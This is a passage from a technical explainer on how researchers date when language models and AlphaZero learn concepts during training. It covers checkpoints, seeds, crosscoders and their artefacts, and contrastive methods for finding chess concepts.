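The choice of event can also change which of two developments seems to come first. Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy, which is how strongly the training signal is concentrated on a concept's directions in the activations, compared with a control task. In Pythia-410M, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 of 12 concepts. The point at which half of the total Concept Energy had built up came before that rise for only 4 of the 12.

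Dates can't be more precise than the gaps between checkpoints. The date of 1,414 for subject–verb agreement is √(1,000 × 2,000), the logarithmic midpoint between two checkpoints, and the fastest improvement happened somewhere between them. Wang and colleagues allow for this by treating two events as simultaneous if their dates differ by less than a factor of about 1.4, which is half the usual gap between their checkpoints on a logarithmic scale.

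Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints per model, one at the start, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Many abilities first appear around step 1,000, where the nearest checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Each step covers about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model reads about two billion tokens between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If two concepts both appear in that interval, the public checkpoints don't show which came first. To find out, an experimenter would have to repeat that part of the training and save more checkpoints.

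### Would another training run give the same date?

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so a different seed may change when the network learns a concept. Van der Wal and colleagues tested this by adding nine new runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which gave them 50 runs including the originals.

The timing was mostly stable. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information began to improve around step 1,000 and were mostly close to their final scores by step 10,000. But in two of the ten runs at the largest size, training error suddenly increased and performance fell sharply. Someone who studied only one of those two runs could have drawn the wrong conclusion about when abilities appear.

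The researchers also divided each run into phases using statistics of the network's weights. For the 160-million-parameter models, the first change of phase came at step 2,000 in every run. For the 410-million-parameter models, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps even without the two failed runs. The timing of such changes can be consistent at one model size and vary widely at another, though these phases aren't concepts.

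Runs with similar average scores can also differ in their individual answers. On multiple-choice tests, two runs of the same size ended with only moderate agreement on individual answers, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A broad skill such as labelling parts of speech may therefore be learned at a similar point in each run even if a narrower concept is not.

AlphaZero shows the same contrast. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second training run and found very similar patterns. But in the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to the Berlin defence as Black's reply, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured a different move. If we dated knowledge of the Berlin defence by the network's preferred move, two of the runs would have no date. Experts consider the two replies about equally good, so the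 networks that avoided the Berlin defence may still have understood it.

### Training steps and exposure

The number of training steps measures how long a model has trained, but not how often it has seen a particular concept. Suppose a model needs three million tokens of examples to learn a concept. If each step includes 100 such tokens on average, the model will learn the concept at step 30,000, and if each includes 200, at step 15,000. But if learning the concept depends mainly on the model's general progress, extra examples may barely change when the model learns it.

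One training run can't separate these explanations, because exposure and training steps increase together. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, separated them by training models on different mixtures. General Python code always made up 70% of the data, while the other 30% varied. Each of 27 artificial tasks appeared in nine runs, and the amount of training on a task typically varied by a factor of four.

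Rubin measured how far the error on each task fell during a run and fitted:

$$\Delta = a + b\log_2 e$$

Here Δ is the fall in the logarithm of the error, *e* is the number of answer tokens from that task and *b* is the extra improvement for each doubling of exposure. More exposure was associated with faster learning on 14 of the 27 tasks, or eight after a correction for running so many tests. (Rubin calls these tasks "teachable", which has nothing to do with teaching a concept to a student model.)

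Rubin then compared how well exposure and training step each explained the error across the nine runs. Exposure was the better predictor for only seven tasks. For most of the others, training step was at least as informative, which suggests that the error often fell because the model was improving in general. This evidence is imperfect because increasing one task's share of the training mixture reduces the share left for other data. Still, when two models have different training data, it makes sense to compare when they learned a concept by exposure as well as by training step.

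This is harder with AlphaZero, which produces its own training data. In the chess study, training began with a million positions from random games, and a newer copy of the network took over the self-play every 1,000 steps. Standard openings started to spread after about 25 of these updates. McGrath and colleagues say this would have happened at a different step if they had updated the self-play network more or less often. The step at which many concepts appeared, around 32,000, is therefore specific to their setup. The order may be more general, since a program probably needs to estimate what pieces are worth before it can judge an opening, but McGrath and colleagues didn't test other setups.

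## How are concepts dated when nobody has named them?

Probes need labelled examples, so they can't date a concept that nobody has defined. Researchers instead need a method that finds candidate concepts in the activations without labels. They can then check which checkpoints contain each candidate.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers call the items features and the list a dictionary. If **x** is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes:

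$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list **f** gives the strength of each feature, and most of these strengths are zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction in activation space. The reconstruction **x̂** is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training pushes **x̂** towards **x** and penalizes the use of many features at once.

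The autoencoder learns features without labels. A person can then try to name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that responds to "people", "students" and "bloggers" probably represents plural nouns for humans. We can still date features that nobody can name.

If we trained a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 500 at one checkpoint would have no connection with feature 500 at the next. Matching features by similarity is unreliable, because autoencoders learn partly different features even from identical activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier study of the language model Llama-3-8B in which only 30% of features recurred when the researchers changed the random seed.

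### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary from several checkpoints together. Every checkpoint *c* processes the same text and produces its own activations **x**<sub>c</sub>. The crosscoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}_c + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^c_{\text{dec}}$$

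Training makes this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert \mathbf{x}_c - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The λ term adds a penalty for every active feature at every checkpoint, proportional to the feature's strength *f*<sub>i</sub> and to the length, or norm, of its direction there. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, a long direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero.

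The norms therefore suggest where a feature is present. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is:

$$\text{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert}{\lVert W^{c_1}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert + \lVert W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert}$$

A value near 0 marks a feature as specific to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 marks it as specific to the later one, and a value near 0.5 means they share it. Here is an invented example:

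| Feature | Norm at early checkpoint | Norm at late checkpoint | RelDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stops | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Words ending in "-ans" | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Plural nouns | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.94 |

We would say that the model had the full-stop feature all along, while the "-ans" feature faded and the plural-noun feature emerged between the two checkpoints. With more checkpoints, we can plot a feature's norm over time and date the feature by when its norm crosses a threshold, as we would with a probe's score.

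### Grammar features in three language models

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how language models learn subject–verb agreement. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters, and picked checkpoints around sharp changes in each model's accuracy or activations. For example, Pythia's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

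| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints, using activations from the middle layer. The test sentences came from three sets of grammar problems, BLiMP, MultiBLiMP and CLAMS. Each problem pairs a grammatical next token with an ungrammatical one, such as "have" and "has" after "The octopi".

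A decoder norm can show that a feature is present, but not that the model uses it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect on the model's answers. They started from this measure of error:

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

The indirect effect (IE) is the change in *m* when the feature's strength is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose the correct token. Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the researchers estimated all the effects together from gradients. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect, which they call the relative indirect effect, or RelIE:

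$$\text{RelIE}^c_i = \frac{|\text{IE}^c_i|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}^{c'}_i|}$$

If the effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, the RelIE values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

To check the estimates, the researchers removed the ten most important features for each kind of problem, one by one. In Pythia, the rank correlation with the measured relative effects averaged 0.95 for RelIE and 0.79 for the relative decoder norm, so the norm is a reasonable but rougher guide to when a feature matters. The comparison may favour RelIE slightly, because the researchers used the same estimated effects to choose the features.

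These are some of the features from the crosscoder for Pythia's last three checkpoints:

| What the feature responds to | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
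| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Many early features responded to particular words or word pieces, and these tended to lose influence. Features for broader grammatical categories appeared later. The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens had most of their important features in common, but some new ones appeared between them even though accuracy had levelled off. OLMo developed similarly, although some simple features, such as one for line breaks, persisted.

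BLOOM's checkpoint at 6 billion tokens had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. A feature for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que" responded to five languages and had almost equal effects at all three later checkpoints. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features than before, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. Much of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from punctuation.

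These dates are coarse because the checkpoints are far apart, and a feature may exist for some time before it affects the output. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the matrix that turns a language model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. The model has to learn this matrix too. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance.

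He et al. found that the readout in three Pythia models changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens into training. This period falls almost entirely between two of the checkpoints in the grammar study. Some features that seem to emerge there may therefore have existed earlier, before the readout could express them.

### Following features through 32 checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model. This let them use each feature's decoder norms to plot how it developed across the checkpoints.

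Some features already existed in the untrained network. They dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and typically lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

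Ge and colleagues also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

To check that decoder norms measure a feature's presence, the researchers returned to probes, this time using labels from the crosscoder. They counted each token that activated a feature as a positive example and trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict those labels. Probes made smaller errors where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. We can therefore use a probe to date a feature even if nobody knows what the feature means. But the probe can't show that the crosscoder picked out a sensible concept.

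Other researchers have since used crosscoders on later stages of training. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes crosscoders trained jointly on a student model before it learned from a stronger teacher, the same student afterward, and the teacher. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow how each feature changes as a model learns several tasks in sequence.

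### When is it the same concept?

To date a concept, we have to decide whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same concept as a feature at another. A crosscoder gives each feature one set of strengths for all checkpoints, so it counts as the same feature if it responds to the same text, even if its direction changes. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. We would have lost track of most of them if we had identified concepts by direction alone.

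A feature's number isn't a reliable guide either. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match images with captions and built a sparse list of 55,296 features into the model itself, so feature 40397 is the same unit of the network throughout training. They looked at the words and images that activated each feature most strongly after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training.

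Some features changed their meaning. Feature 40397 responded to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another responded to eye makeup and later to conjunctivitis. A third responded to red fruits and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to dog roses as well as their hips.

Feature 40397 represented goatees before it represented David Beckham, so the date it first became active is not the date the model learned the concept of Beckham. It is less clear how to date a feature that changed from representing footballers in general to representing Lionel Messi, because this might be one concept becoming narrower or a new concept replacing an old one. Qin and colleagues leave open whether such changes reflect knowledge or noise.

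Schut and colleagues define a concept as information that helps with a task, so it makes most sense to identify a feature by what activates it and how it affects the output. For example, we might count a feature as the same at two checkpoints only if at least half of the 100 images that activate it most strongly are the same at both. The cut-off would be arbitrary, like a probe's threshold, but it would distinguish a feature that responds to Beckham from one that responds to goatees.

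A crosscoder would probably separate them too, because its features can't change what they respond to. But it can also split one concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different period of training. The latest could easily be mistaken for a new concept.

This splitting increased as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 features, although almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. Ge and colleagues saw it mainly in features that are active very often. So before we call a late feature new, we should look for an earlier feature that has a similar direction and is active on similar text.

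### Features that only look new

The crosscoder's penalty can also hide a concept at an early checkpoint. Suppose a concept contributes an amount *a* to the activations at some checkpoint, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with an amount *d*. The part of the loss that depends on *d* is:

$$(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$$

The best reconstruction is *d* = *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept that contributes 2.0 at the late checkpoint and 0.4 at the early one is reconstructed as 1.5 and zero. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, so the concept looks completely new, even though it was already present at the early checkpoint at a fifth of its later strength.

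Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this Complete Shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They also describe Latent Decoupling, where other features reconstruct the concept in one of the models. In the simplest case, the crosscoder stores one shared concept as two features, one for each model. If both directions have a norm of 1 and the strength is 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for either one shared feature or two separate ones, so it does not favour the correct description.

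They tested for both errors in a crosscoder trained on versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B from before and after it was trained as a chatbot. The crosscoder's decoder norms indicated that 3,176 features belonged only to the chatbot. For each of these, the researchers found the multiple of the feature's chatbot direction that best fit the original model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best fit the chatbot's. A ratio near 0 means only the chatbot has the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. By this test, most of the 3,176 features were not exclusive to the chatbot.

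A different training method, BatchTopK, largely fixed the problem. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize the norms. Bayazit and colleagues used the same kind of penalty that caused the problem, so their crosscoders may have made similar errors, though Minder and colleagues didn't study checkpoints from a model's original training. Complete Shrinkage would make a concept that grows gradually look newer than it is.

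### Random seeds and very large activations

BatchTopK and related methods have another weakness, which Delisle and Tan described in November 2026. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activations are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variation lies along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction with one feature, or with several features whose components in other directions cancel out, and different random seeds produce different combinations. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3).

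These features look extremely important because removing one can damage the model's predictions. Removing (1, −1) from the first pair, for example, leaves (1, 1), which has an unwanted second component. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features failed to recur with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, from step 71,000 and the end of training. When they retrained with another seed, only 2.7% of the 50 most important features recurred on average. The figure rose to 93% when they removed the dominant direction before training the crosscoder and added it back to the reconstruction. Without this fix, a list of the most important features would have been almost entirely artefacts. Even with it, about a third of all features in the dictionary depended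 on the seed.

Autoencoders with the older kind of penalty, which increases with the strength of each feature, mostly avoid this problem. In these autoencoders, 95% to 100% of the 50 most important features recurred, which gives more reason to trust the leading features in the grammar study. But this penalty can also cause Complete Shrinkage.

The penalty also affects how many features look specific to a checkpoint. In the same pair of Pythia checkpoints, the share of features found only at the earlier one fell from 13.4% to 0.15% when Delisle and Tan tripled the penalty. A version that penalized both checkpoints' directions jointly found none. (The 13.4% is the least credible figure, because that crosscoder used more than 2,400 features at a time and was hardly sparse.)

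The choice of checkpoints matters too. He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the readout weights of Pythia-1B, and 24% of its features peaked early and then decayed. That share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

### Concepts that the dictionary misses

A dictionary with too few features can miss a concept. Ge and colleagues got better reconstructions with larger dictionaries, but a crosscoder needs more computing resources as the dictionary or the number of checkpoints grows. Their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M had 128 features per activation dimension, while the one for Pythia-6.9B had only eight. They suspect the smaller dictionary explains why the larger model's features filled a smaller share of its activation space.

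Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. A concept that matters for one token in a million would come up about 400 times in the 400 million tokens that Bayazit and colleagues used, and a feature for it would barely reduce the average reconstruction error.

A good overall score doesn't rule this out. One of Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variation in the activations of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, but almost all of that variation lay along the dominant direction. The autoencoder failed to explain 33% of the variation in the other directions.

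The crosscoder for Pythia's last three checkpoints was also least accurate at the last one, where a new concept would be most likely. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the model's real activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's prediction error rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. This is partly because the early checkpoints predicted poorly anyway, but the crosscoder clearly lost a good deal of what the trained model was using.

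### Has anyone dated a concept that people lacked?

None of these studies has. The features they describe, such as plural nouns and dog roses, represent things that people already know about.

The best candidates are the features that nobody could name. Among the most influential features for English and French agreement in BLOOM, six were specific to the final checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues could describe only one, which responded to punctuation. The other five became important sometime between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. They might be grammatical ideas that linguists lack, but they might equally be mixtures of familiar ideas, artefacts of the dictionary or something ordinary that the annotators didn't recognize.

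Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to understand some of the concepts a model uses, but they didn't investigate whether these five were among them. A first step would be to check whether the same features recur with another seed. If they do, someone would still have to show that the features carry useful information that linguists don't already describe in other terms.

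## How can two checkpoints be used to find concepts learned late?

A crosscoder lists everything that changed between checkpoints, and most of it is familiar. Schut and colleagues narrowed the search in AlphaZero to positions where the final network and a somewhat earlier checkpoint preferred different moves. They then searched those positions for concepts that could explain the final network's choice.

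### Choosing positions where two versions disagree

The researchers first had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. The trained program always plays the same way from a given position on the same hardware, so to get different games, they started from different openings in a standard encyclopedia.

They then compared the final network with the checkpoint from step 512,000, which was 75 Elo points weaker. They kept only the positions where the two networks gave their highest probability to different moves. This left 3,974 positions, or about three per game. The published version likens this to contrastive decoding, a way of generating text that favours words to which a strong language model gives a much higher probability than a weak one does.

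The preprint and Schut's thesis both give the final version an expected score of 0.68 against the weaker one. The standard Elo formula gives about 0.61 for their rating gap, and a score of 0.68 would need a gap of about 131 points. (One line in the thesis's appendix gives the gap as 61 points, which would make the expected score 0.59.) The error doesn't affect the method, but it overstates the final version's advantage. The weaker version should still take about 39% of the points, so we can't assume that the final version's move is better whenever the two disagree.

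The comparison also leaves out the search. A disagreement shows that the network's first choice changed late in training, but the full program, which combines the network with search, may have been able to find the final network's move much earlier. In Hex, the full program began to pass tests of a concept before its network could pass them alone.

### From a choice of moves to a concept vector

For each position, the researchers ran the final version's search and compared the line of play it chose with worse lines it had considered. In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue their attack on the king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. If we compare the positions that follow each move, we might find something in the activations that is consistently higher after the retreat.

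Schut and colleagues considered three reasons why AlphaZero might choose one line over another. The chosen line may increase something good, such as piece activity, or avoid something bad, such as losing a piece. Or the lines may be about equally good, in which case the choice is arbitrary and there is no concept to find. To exclude arbitrary choices, they required an inferior line to have a value at least 0.20 lower, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, "and/or" a visit count lower by at least 10% of the most visited move's count.

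They followed each line for 5 or 10 positions. For the longer lines, they got more comparisons by also using inferior lines that branched off after the first few moves. The network represents each position from the perspective of the player to move, so they sometimes used only every second position to look for concepts that mattered to one player.

The concept vector **v** is the solution to this problem:

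$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}^+_t \geq \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}^-_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,\ j \leq \tilde{T}$$

Here **z**<sup>+</sup><sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and **z**<sup>−</sup><sub>t,j</sub> is the list at step *t* of the inferior line that branches off at step *j*. *T* is the length of the lines, and *T̃* is the last step at which an inferior line can branch off. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high on the concept as the inferior line at every step. The L1 norm, ‖**v**‖<sub>1</sub>, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The researchers minimize it to try to remove irrelevant detail from the concept, because doing so tends to set most coefficients to zero.

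Here is an invented example with only two activations:

| Step | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

If **v** = (*a*, *b*), the constraints are 2*a* + *b* ≥ 0 and 2*a* − *b* ≥ 0. The vector (0, 0) satisfies both, and no vector has a smaller norm. The same is true with 16,384 activations, so the solution to the problem as printed is always the zero vector, which is useless.

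The usual remedy is to require a margin, for instance that the chosen line score at least 1 point higher. The constraints then become 2*a* + *b* ≥ 1 and 2*a* − *b* ≥ 1, and the solution is (0.5, 0). The second activation gets a weight of 0 because it is higher in the chosen line at one step and lower at the other. The size of the margin doesn't matter much, because a margin of 2 gives (1, 0), which points in the same direction.

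The formulas in the preprint, the published article and Schut's thesis have no margin or other condition that excludes a zero vector. The researchers presumably used one, because a zero vector would satisfy every constraint in their tests, and their vectors did not satisfy them all. But anyone repeating the study has to guess what it was.

The method also doesn't show whether a line was chosen because it increases something good or because it avoids something bad. For the second case, the researchers reverse the inequality, but this only changes the sign of the solution, which in the example would be (−0.5, 0) instead of (0.5, 0). Someone has to look at the chess positions to decide which description fits.

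A more serious problem is that, with lines of five positions and one inferior line, only five constraints have to determine 16,384 coefficients. A solution almost always exists, because with so many activations, nearly any five comparisons can be satisfied. If one does exist, adding a margin guarantees a best solution that uses no more than five activations. A vector that explains AlphaZero's choice in the position it came from is therefore very weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of their vectors apply to only one position, and they discard such vectors with a later test in which a student has to learn from the concept's examples.

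### Can the method find concepts that people already know?

To check the method, the researchers used it to find vectors for known concepts, then counted how often the constraints held on examples they had set aside. A vector with no connection to the concept should satisfy about half of them. These are the averages for layer 19:

| Known concepts | Share of constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| Whether a type of piece is on the board | 0.99 |
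| Concepts from Stockfish | 0.76 |
| Themes from strategic puzzles | 0.92 |
| Openings | 1.00 |

The result for pieces is the least impressive, because the researchers made the negative examples by removing the piece from the board, and AlphaZero's input already includes the position of every piece.

The scores behind the Stockfish average vary widely. The vectors for White's mobility scored 1.0, while the vectors for the difference between White's and Black's mobility scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Several vectors did worse than guessing, including a few for knights that scored 0.0. The method can miss concepts that Stockfish's programmers wrote down, so it will probably also miss some that nobody has named.

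The strategic puzzles are the most relevant check because the researchers compared chosen and inferior lines, as they did in the search for new concepts. The puzzles come from a collection with 100 positions for each theme, such as open files or good squares for knights. But each of the vectors for these puzzles had to fit many positions that a person had already grouped by theme, whereas Schut describes a separate problem for each position in the search for new concepts. When the researchers varied the number of examples, they needed about 10 to 25 positions to get close to full accuracy.

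The 0.92 might also reflect how the test was built. The inferior lines all had clearly lower values, so a vector that only represented that the player is doing well could satisfy most of the constraints for every theme. Layer 19 feeds the part of the network that estimates the value, so it must contain this kind of information. We could check this by testing the vector for open files on puzzles about knights. If it does as well on those as on puzzles about open files, it isn't a vector for open files.

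Even a vector that detects a concept may have no influence on AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues tested this by amplifying the vectors for the strategic themes. They replaced the activations **z** with:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The number α controls how much of the original activations the researchers replace, and β controls how much of the concept they add. They then let the rest of the network choose a move without search and checked whether it was one of the puzzle's correct solutions. Amplifying a theme's vector could raise the network's score on that theme's puzzles. The improvement was largest for vectors that had done best on held-out constraints, which suggests that those constraints measure something useful.

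This result is harder to interpret because the nudge is so small. The best value of β was 0.01. If the original activations have a length of 100 and α is 0.5, the formula halves them to 50 and adds a vector of length 0.5. This addition could still matter, because a sparse vector puts all of it into a few activations. But in a trial on two themes, the score in layer 19 was 60.4 with β at 0.01 and 60.2 with β at 0.25, so adding 25 times as much of the concept made almost no difference. Some of the improvement may have come from shrinking the original activations. A good control would shrink them by the same amount and add a random vector, or the vector for another theme.

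The test also used only themes that people had named. It is evidence that the method can find vectors that affect AlphaZero's moves, but each new vector would need its own test.

### One dictionary for many choices

Learning a single dictionary from many choices is another way to avoid vectors that fit only one position. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. The training data came from 200,000 positions in games between computer programs. For each position, Poupart sampled a better and a worse continuation from the network's own evaluations, without a full tree search.

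The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position in one of the two lines. It has 2,048 features, divided into common features, **c**, and differentiating features, **d**. Besides the usual penalties, training minimizes:

$$\lVert \mathbf{c}^+ - \mathbf{c}^- \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{d}^+ \odot \mathbf{d}^- \rVert_1$$

The plus and minus signs mark the better and worse lines, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. The first term pushes the common features to be equally strong in both lines. The second penalizes a differentiating feature for being active in both. For example, a differentiating feature with strengths of 3 and 0 adds no penalty, while one with strengths of 3 and 1 adds 3. The common features should therefore describe the starting position, and the differentiating features should describe how the two plans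 differ.

In practice, the separation was weak. Poupart trained a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from the better or the worse line. When the probe chose the better line, it was right 54.1% of the time using the common features, 57.5% using the differentiating features and 58.4% using both. Guessing would be right about half the time. (The paper's text says the common features did better than the differentiating ones, but its table shows the opposite.)

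Poupart's result bears on whether the vectors for strategic themes could just mean "this is going well for me". If that signal were strong and easy to read, Poupart's probe should have done much better. But this is limited evidence, because Poupart didn't require a minimum difference in value between the two lines, so many of the worse lines may have been nearly as good.

The features Poupart could interpret were familiar ones, such as threats by a rook and the protection of pieces. Others responded to a single square, or to a single line of play, as an entry in a lookup table would. So a shared dictionary can also contain features that apply to only one position.

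Poupart's main experiment compares two plans within one network, so it doesn't show when a concept was learned. A short appendix compares four checkpoints of a ten-layer network, with Elo ratings of 1893, 3051, 4012 and 4238 in games between programs. Stronger checkpoints seemed to use fewer features at a time. Poupart also measured how much the features in the strongest checkpoint's last layer overlapped with those in the next strongest checkpoint, but warned against firm conclusions. Each checkpoint had its own autoencoder, which makes features hard to match, so Poupart suggests a shared dictionary with separate encoders and decoders, much like a crosscoder.

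### Does "learned late" mean "beyond humans"?

Schut argues that comparing these two checkpoints makes it more likely that the concepts found are ones people don't know. Both versions of AlphaZero were stronger than the best human player, so anything the final version learned after step 512,000 was learned when it already played better than any person.

McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts became readable from AlphaZero's activations during one period of rapid learning, mostly well before step 512,000. The network is therefore unlikely to first learn about king safety or mobility in the last part of training. But a concept learned then could still be one humans know, because grandmasters know a great deal that isn't on Stockfish's list of concepts. A program can also be stronger than any human while lacking a particular human idea, because it can make up for the gap with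 other strengths.

In the notation for what humans and machines know, checkpoint disagreement looks for M<sub>final</sub> − M<sub>512K</sub>, while the researchers want M<sub>final</sub> − H. These are the same only if the earlier checkpoint knows exactly those parts of AlphaZero's final knowledge that humans know. Otherwise, there are two kinds of error:

| | Humans know the concept | Humans don't know it |
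|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero learned it before step 512,000 | Correctly left out | Missed |
| AlphaZero learned it after step 512,000 | Wrongly included | Found |

The concepts this method misses may be the most important ones. If AlphaZero overtook human players partly because it learned concepts that they lacked, it learned those concepts before step 512,000, and both checkpoints may apply them equally well. Both would then choose the same move, and the method would discard the position.

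Using an earlier checkpoint, perhaps one about as strong as a grandmaster, would find more of these concepts. It would also include more ideas that grandmasters already have, since a network and a person of the same strength won't have the same knowledge. Changing the checkpoint reduces one error but increases the other, so the researchers needed a separate measure of whether a concept was new to humans.

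The two networks may also disagree without either having learned anything. In one puzzle from the study, AlphaZero forces a draw by advancing a pawn to g4. A grandmaster objected that "g4 is basically offering a draw", because other moves also led to a draw but gave a human opponent more chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training rewards all draws equally, so it gave AlphaZero no reason to prefer those moves.

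Schut and colleagues used only puzzles on which the final network and the checkpoint from step 512,000 disagreed. The two networks therefore disagreed on this position, but the earlier one may simply have chosen another move that also led to a draw. In a second puzzle, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1 in a drawn position where the grandmaster preferred other moves. The researchers call this puzzle a shortcoming of their method, because too many moves were viable for anyone to learn a concept from the one AlphaZero chose.

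The researchers decided not to require the best move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because AlphaZero's value estimates are noisy and such a filter would mostly have kept positions with an immediate tactical solution. Slow strategic plans, which were among the ideas they most wanted to find, often have only a small advantage over the alternatives. This choice is reasonable, but some arbitrary disagreements will remain as a result.

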